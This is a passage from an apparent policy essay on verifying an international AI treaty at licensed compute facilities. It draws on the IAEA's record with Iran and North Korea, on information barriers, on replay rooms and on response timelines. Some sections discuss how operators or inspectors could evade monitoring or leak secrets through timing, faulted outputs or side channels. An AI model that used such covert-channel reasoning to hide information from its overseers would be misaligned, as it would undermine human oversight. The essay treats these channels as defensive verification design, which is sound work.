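The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules, called managed access, for protecting secrets during a challenge inspection. The host country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or let only certain inspectors into a room. It can also limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. Governments have tried these rules for challenge inspections only in exercises. The IAEA's Additional Protocol also allows managed access.

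Much of this would work for the physical checks at an AI facility. Staff could cover whiteboards and turn off screens before inspectors counted chips or traced cables. Inspectors could also choose measurements that reveal less. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that inspectors checking limits on data links need to see only the amount and speed of traffic, while network taps typically record its content. At a facility licensed to train models, though, the amount of traffic would not show whether a run was legal.

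Managed access is much less useful for judging experiments. In a chemical inspection, an instrument can be set to report a nerve agent without revealing a company's secret catalyst, because the two are different molecules. In AI research, the forbidden method and the valuable one may be the same 50 lines of code, so an operator that covered those lines to protect its secret would also hide what the inspectors came to check.

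Nuclear scientists faced a similar problem with warheads, because the radiation that would prove a sealed container holds a real warhead also reveals parts of its design. They proposed an information barrier, an instrument that takes the full measurement but shows only a green or red light. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such instruments to check, for instance, whether a container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. They never put the instruments into regular use.

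The host must be certain that the box sends out only the colour of the light, and the inspector must be certain that nobody has rigged it to show green. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that three decades of research have failed to produce electronics that both sides can trust, apart from extremely simple chips. In one demonstrated attack, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon. They added no parts, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

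A Princeton team built a barrier for warhead inspections with a processor from 1975, the kind used in the Apple II home computer, because nobody designing it then could have planned to cheat on a future inspection. That is a clever solution for counting radiation, but a 1975 processor can't replay the training of a large AI model.

Even with a perfect barrier, each answer would reveal a little information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one possibility among a million. A rival that could ask whatever it liked might slowly reconstruct a training recipe, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit their number.

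### Replay without a shared machine

Replay, in which inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work, raises the question of whose computer should see the secrets.

| Who trusts the replay machine | What inspectors can establish | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | Which code ran and what it produced | The machine could leak everything it sees |
| Operator only | Whether each job stayed within agreed limits on data and computing | Inspectors can't read the code |
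| Both | The answers to agreed questions | Nobody knows how to prove a fast chip is clean |
| Neither, so each side brings its own | The same, if the two machines agree | Deliberate faults can leak a little |

Cankaya recommends the last arrangement and advises researchers to put very little effort into chips that both sides could trust. The replay would take place in an isolated room at the operator's site. Inspectors would send a request over a one-way data link. The operator would supply the original records, and each side's machine would run the replay. A result would leave the room only if the machines' outputs matched.

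The result could carry a hidden message in its timing or in the light on the fibre. The operator's equipment would therefore convert the result to an electrical signal, delay it slightly and send it out again. An optical splitter would let inspectors confirm that the operator hadn't altered the result. The records would never leave the site, even encrypted.

An inspectorate's machine could still leak one bit each time it deliberately produced a wrong answer and stopped a result from leaving. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. If the limit were ten a month, a one-page description of a training method, about 16,000 bits, would take over 130 years to leak. The design is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. If someone does, the inspectorate's machine should stay in the room permanently, because its memory would have held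 the secrets.

Harack and colleagues proposed a data centre that both sides have verified, which can run computations on private data without exposing it. It would work alongside special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. A shared centre could serve many sites, so it makes sense for a treaty covering thousands of data centres. For a few licensed facilities, a room at each site seems safer. A shared centre would collect several operators' most valuable secrets in one place, and both sides would still have to find a way to trust its chips.

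RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a similar compromise, a design that protects weights, algorithms and user data with strict partitions and one-way links. RAND says such centres could be built now with proven technology, but they would have fixed software and limited connections. Researchers who change their code every day could hardly work in one. The design would suit the replay room better, since the checking software should change slowly anyway.

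Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a trusted machine, and Cankaya would switch to them once they are good enough. But even with a practical proof for training, inspectors would have to write the rule that the proof checks. If the operator has invented a new training method, inspectors can't decide whether the rule should allow it without learning quite a lot about it.

### How much could leak through the walls

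A hidden device might also bypass the monitored cables and send data out of the building by radio, through the power lines or as vibrations in the cooling pipes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that metal enclosures, filters, sensors and inspections could limit this leakage to a few kilobits per second. The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight server racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks.

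The estimate comes from a three-week survey of earlier research, and nobody has built the design. The price excludes guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. MIRI was mainly concerned with operators smuggling out the results of forbidden work, but the same defences would limit a hidden transmitter in an inspector's equipment.

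A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 8 trillion bits. Sending them at 1 kilobit per second would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. The table shows the same calculation for smaller secrets.

| What leaks | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
| Model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each | 400 gigabytes | 100 years |
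| 5,000 pages of code | 10 megabytes | 22 hours |
| One-page description of a method | 2 kilobytes | 16 seconds |

The times for weights are somewhat optimistic because weights can be compressed. At 5 kilobits per second, the trillion-weight model would take about 50 years to leak, but compressing it sixteenfold would cut that to about three. That would still give inspectors a good chance of finding the device. But no realistic limit on leakage protects a one-page idea. Cutting the rate to one bit per second would delay its leak by only four and a half hours.

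A thief wouldn't need a transmitter for that anyway. An inspector could memorise the idea and walk out with it.

### Secrecy rules for inspectors

Existing inspectorates rely on legal duties to stop inspectors from revealing secrets. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work, or to take instructions from any government. A state can also ask to keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors may examine it but not take it away.

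OPCW employees sign individual secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. The organisation classifies its information by sensitivity and shares it only with people who need it. After a serious breach, the Director-General can lift an employee's legal immunity so that a national court can try the case. The organisation accepts no liability for what its employees disclose.

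An AI inspectorate could copy most of these rules, especially the requirement to read sensitive material only on site. Five years of secrecy would be too short, however. A company's trade secret loses value as competitors catch up, but a dangerous training method could remain dangerous for as long as the ban lasts, and might become easier to use as chips improved. The duty of secrecy should last until the inspectorate releases the information.

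A secrecy agreement is unlikely to stop an inspector whose own government wants the secret, because that government could order the disclosure, reward it and refuse to prosecute. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would see everything and report only whether a state was complying. They warn that this works only if both sides believe that the monitor is impartial and that neither side can infiltrate it. Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch each other. This would make it harder for inspectors to copy files, but they could still remember ideas they had seen.

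Dividing the inspection work by nationality is probably the best arrangement for a licensed facility. American and Chinese inspectors could count chips, guard the doors and witness the random draws at each other's facilities. Inspectors from countries without leading AI companies would read the code, attend the research meetings and judge the experiments. Only two or three of them would see any one method in full, and they would report whether the work complied with the rules without describing the method.

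This would weaken the veto that the 2025 draft gives American and Chinese inspectors over each training run, because they would be voting on code they had not read. In a disputed case, each government might want its own expert to read the code. The treaty could allow that a few times a year, provided the expert reads it in a supervised room at the facility and leaves without notes. The operator would have to assume that the expert's government would learn the main idea. If an idea is so dangerous that no rival should learn it, the inspectorate should refuse to license the experiment.

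## From a discrepancy to a finding and a response

Suppose the inspectors at a licensed facility can't account for 3 percent of the previous day's compute. The cause could be a crashed job, a faulty meter or a forbidden experiment. Somebody has to decide what to ask, how long to wait for an answer and when to stop the machines. The IAEA has a procedure for similar discrepancies in nuclear safeguards, but the most serious cases have taken it years.

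### The steps at the IAEA

When records and measurements disagree, the agency first asks for an explanation. If the cause is a typing error or a faulty scale, the matter usually ends there. If the explanation doesn't fit the evidence, inspectors ask for documents, samples or another visit, and the director general can demand a special inspection, as he did in North Korea in 1993. The director general reports whatever remains unresolved to the 35-country Board of Governors, which votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. If the Board finds that it has, the agency's statute requires the Board to notify the UN Security Council, which may act against the state, as Kerr explains in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

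The Board can also find that the agency is unable to verify that a state has kept its nuclear material in peaceful use. This finding doesn't require proof that any material is missing, so a state can't avoid it just by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. An AI treaty should copy this rule. Chips keep no trace of past work, so an operator that destroyed its logs could otherwise argue that no violation had been proved.

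The statute doesn't say how soon the Board must go to the Security Council, and in Iran's case the Board has twice waited.

### Iran from 2002 to 2006

| Date | Event | Months since the revelations |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An exiled opposition group reveals two secret nuclear sites | 0 |
| June 2003 | The director general reports undeclared nuclear work to the Board | 10 |
| November 2004 | Iran suspends enrichment during talks with France, Germany and Britain | 27 |
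| September 2005 | The Board finds that Iran has violated its safeguards agreement | 37 |
| 4 February 2006 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
| 23 December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions | 52 |

Much of the delay was spent on diplomacy, which helped produce a pause of over a year in Iran's enrichment work. It also helped win the support of Russia and China, which can veto Security Council decisions. Both had abstained in September 2005 but voted for the referral in February, and it passed 27 to 3. In return, the other powers agreed that the Council would wait until after the Board's March meeting before deciding on any action. The December sanctions covered Iran's trade in sensitive nuclear materials and technology, according to AFP.

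The inspectors also lost some of their access because of the referral. Iran had been following the Additional Protocol voluntarily, and it stopped as soon as the Board voted. At Iran's request, the agency removed the cameras and seals that the basic safeguards agreement didn't require. It finished on 12 February, a day after Iran began feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge, so the inspectors could no longer monitor part of the programme just as it restarted. An AI treaty should make all its monitoring compulsory, because an operator can retaliate against an accusation by withdrawing any access it gave voluntarily.

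The investigation didn't settle the main question either. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr, 2011) reports that in December 2011, more than nine years after the revelations, the agency had still neither stated definitively that Iran had pursued nuclear weapons nor concluded that its programme was entirely peaceful.

### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

The 2015 nuclear deal, which also limited Iran's research, gave inspectors much more access. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began abandoning its commitments a year later. In February 2021 Iran dropped the rest, including the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that it can never restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges.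 If inspectors returned, they could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they wouldn't know how many it had built in the meantime.

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, so they kept good track of the uranium until June 2025. The agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The full stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity.

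On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

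The two sides agreed on terms for new inspections in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to check the tunnels, but Iran refused. American and Israeli forces attacked again later that month.

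By June 2026 the IAEA could not give the amount, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, but since the February attacks inspectors had visited only those at the Bushehr power station. The 2025 strikes had left 13 of the 22 undamaged.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding. The four Western powers behind the resolution described this delay as patience and prudence in a joint statement, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, and this time Russia and China voted against. Their Security Council vetoes make new sanctions unlikely, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).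 The Council's earlier sanctions had come back into force in 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes, so much of the available pressure was already in use.

At a Security Council meeting in October, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). A month later, the agency still didn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). At the Board's November meeting, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Inspectors should normally verify such highly enriched uranium every month, but they had not seen Iran's for 17 months.

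Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and has asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Those fears are reasonable, since an attacker could use a list of storage sites to choose targets, but they are a weaker excuse for closing the undamaged sites to inspectors. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect the same argument from any state that fears an attack on its data centres, and the treaty should forbid attacks on facilities that are open to inspection.

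### North Korea's two expulsions

In December 2002 North Korea broke the agency's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The seals had covered about 8,000 spent fuel rods. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in February. In October North Korea announced that it had finished extracting the plutonium from the rods. The Council didn't impose nuclear sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

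Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement to shut Yongbyon down. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and tested a second bomb 39 days after they left.

North Korea's expulsion of the inspectors showed that something was wrong, with no need to analyse a sample. In 2003 other governments had about nine months to act before the plutonium was ready. The inspectors had done their job, but no government was willing to use force or able to offer a deal that North Korea would keep.

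### How long an AI inspectorate would have

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month. The table shows how long a licensed cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the 2025 draft agreement bans training. It assumes each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | At full speed | At half speed | Full-speed runs in a month |
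|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11.3 days | 22.6 days | 2 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours | 259 |

In the 42 months between the revelations about Iran and the first referral, the smaller cluster could have completed about 110 of these runs.

With 1,024 chips, inspectors would have enough time if they were organised. They might notice the gap within a day, give the operator a day to explain it, spend two days replaying samples and take one more day to decide. By then, a full-speed run would be about 44 percent complete. Inspectors would also have to seal the partly trained weights, or the operator could resume the run somewhere else.

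With 100,000 chips, the run would be more than 70 percent complete before anyone decided how to respond, even with hourly accounts and only an hour of questions, so the machines would have to pause automatically when an alarm went off. A small trial of a banned method could finish in 16 minutes or less on either cluster, so inspectors would usually discover it afterwards, and only the fear of being caught could prevent it.

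A finished model does little harm until somebody uses it or removes it from the facility. When an alarm is raised, inspectors should therefore first block outgoing network traffic and search anyone leaving. They can do both in minutes with hardly any disruption to honest research.

### Pausing a run and cutting the power

Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft includes the usual tools of international pressure against states that refuse to comply: export restrictions on AI chips and chip-making equipment, economic sanctions, and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt the dangerous project itself. These measures mainly target countries that stay outside the agreement or run secret programmes. A licensed facility needs milder responses that work faster.

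One possible arrangement is below.

| Response | Who decides | Time limit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one job and block outgoing traffic | Two resident inspectors of different nationalities | Minutes | An unexplained alarm |
| Cut power to the racks and seal the drives | The head of the resident team | One hour | No credible explanation, or refusal of access |
| Suspend the licence | The head of the inspectorate | Three days | A failed replay or missing records |
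| Impose sanctions | Member states | Weeks | A formal finding |

The early steps can have a low standard of proof because they are cheap and reversible. At 2025 prices, 1,024 H100s cost about $32 million. If the chips last four years, a lost day costs roughly $22,000, plus the researchers' time. At a site with 100,000 chips, a lost day costs about $2.1 million. But a rival's inspectors could abuse pauses to slow the facility's research, so each pause should end after 24 hours unless the head of the team confirms it, and the inspectorate should compensate operators for false alarms.

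Inspectors could cut the power with a sealed switch on the supply cable. A better design would keep the power on only as long as the inspectorate renewed its permission every day. Expelling the inspectors would then shut the facility down, whereas in Iran and North Korea the equipment could keep running after they had gone. The host country's electricians could bypass the switch, perhaps within hours, but other governments would know at once that they had a crisis, because nobody could mistake the bypass for an accident.

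The AI treaty would have the same weakness as the nuclear one when its members had to respond to a violation. Enforcement depends on what individual governments want, especially the great powers, as Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. Russia protected Syria from stronger measures at the Security Council after chemical weapons inspectors had found Syria in violation. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would run the Executive Council, so a suspected violator would often help decide its own case.

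Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. This is probably the best protection available. If the treaty says that a blocked inspection automatically suspends the licence, the suspected country can't veto the suspension. It can still ignore the suspension, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty.

### Who decides under Plan A

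Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an American-Chinese deal, relies on a more drastic threat. Each country would be able to destroy much of the other's computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see what every chip is doing but says almost nothing about how they would agree on what to forbid. In one of the plan's episodes, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

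The critic thinks governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without rules for settling disputes. An agreement normally narrows what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails, because radar can detect a missile launch, while the equivalent warning for AI might come from a divided panel of experts deciding that a research result was dangerous. A government might also use the threat for unrelated reasons, for instance because its economy depended less on AI chips and would suffer less if both sides lost theirs.

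One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the right choice, but would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. He argued that open research combined with the mutual threat would be significantly better than the present situation, even if governments had to improvise case by case.

He may be right that it would be an improvement, but that doesn't answer the critic's point that governments might refuse to sign. The problem is smaller at a licensed facility because the licence already specifies what the operator may do, and most disputes would be about what happened. Disputes over new methods would still arise, probably within weeks. The treaty could suspend a disputed method for 30 days while inspectors from countries without leading AI companies prepared a ruling. The critic doubts that either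 power would let other countries break a tie. The two powers might accept this for a month's pause, though probably not for a permanent ban.

### How much doubt to accept

The 1963 test-ban talks dealt with on-site inspections because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the doubtful sites. Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven, and the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said an American negotiator had told the Soviets that two to four visits would be enough, which Washington denied.

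Suppose there had been 70 doubtful tremors a year and inspectors had chosen which to investigate at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have had a 4 percent chance of finding it, and seven a 10 percent chance. If ten were tests, three inspections would have had a 37 percent chance of finding at least one, and seven a 68 percent chance. Seven inspections would have been much better than three at detecting a testing programme, but neither number would have been likely to detect a single test. A government's preference therefore depended on whether it feared a single test or a programme, and on how much spying it would put up with.

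An AI inspectorate would face a similar choice about alarms. With daily accounts and a 5 percent false alarm rate, ten honest facilities would produce about 180 false alarms a year. If inspectors could explain 95 percent of them from operators' logs, nine would remain. If replays and interviews then cleared nine-tenths of those, about one innocent case a year would still look suspicious. If there was also one real violation a year, and the same checks usually failed to clear it, the member states would receive about two cases a year and have to guess which one was real.

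They could suspend a licence for a long period after a single unresolved case, but this would punish an innocent operator almost every year. Or they could wait for a second unresolved case at the same facility within a year. If false alarms were independent, this would happen to one of the ten honest facilities only about once in 26 years. But an operator that needed just one forbidden experiment could then run it and keep its licence.
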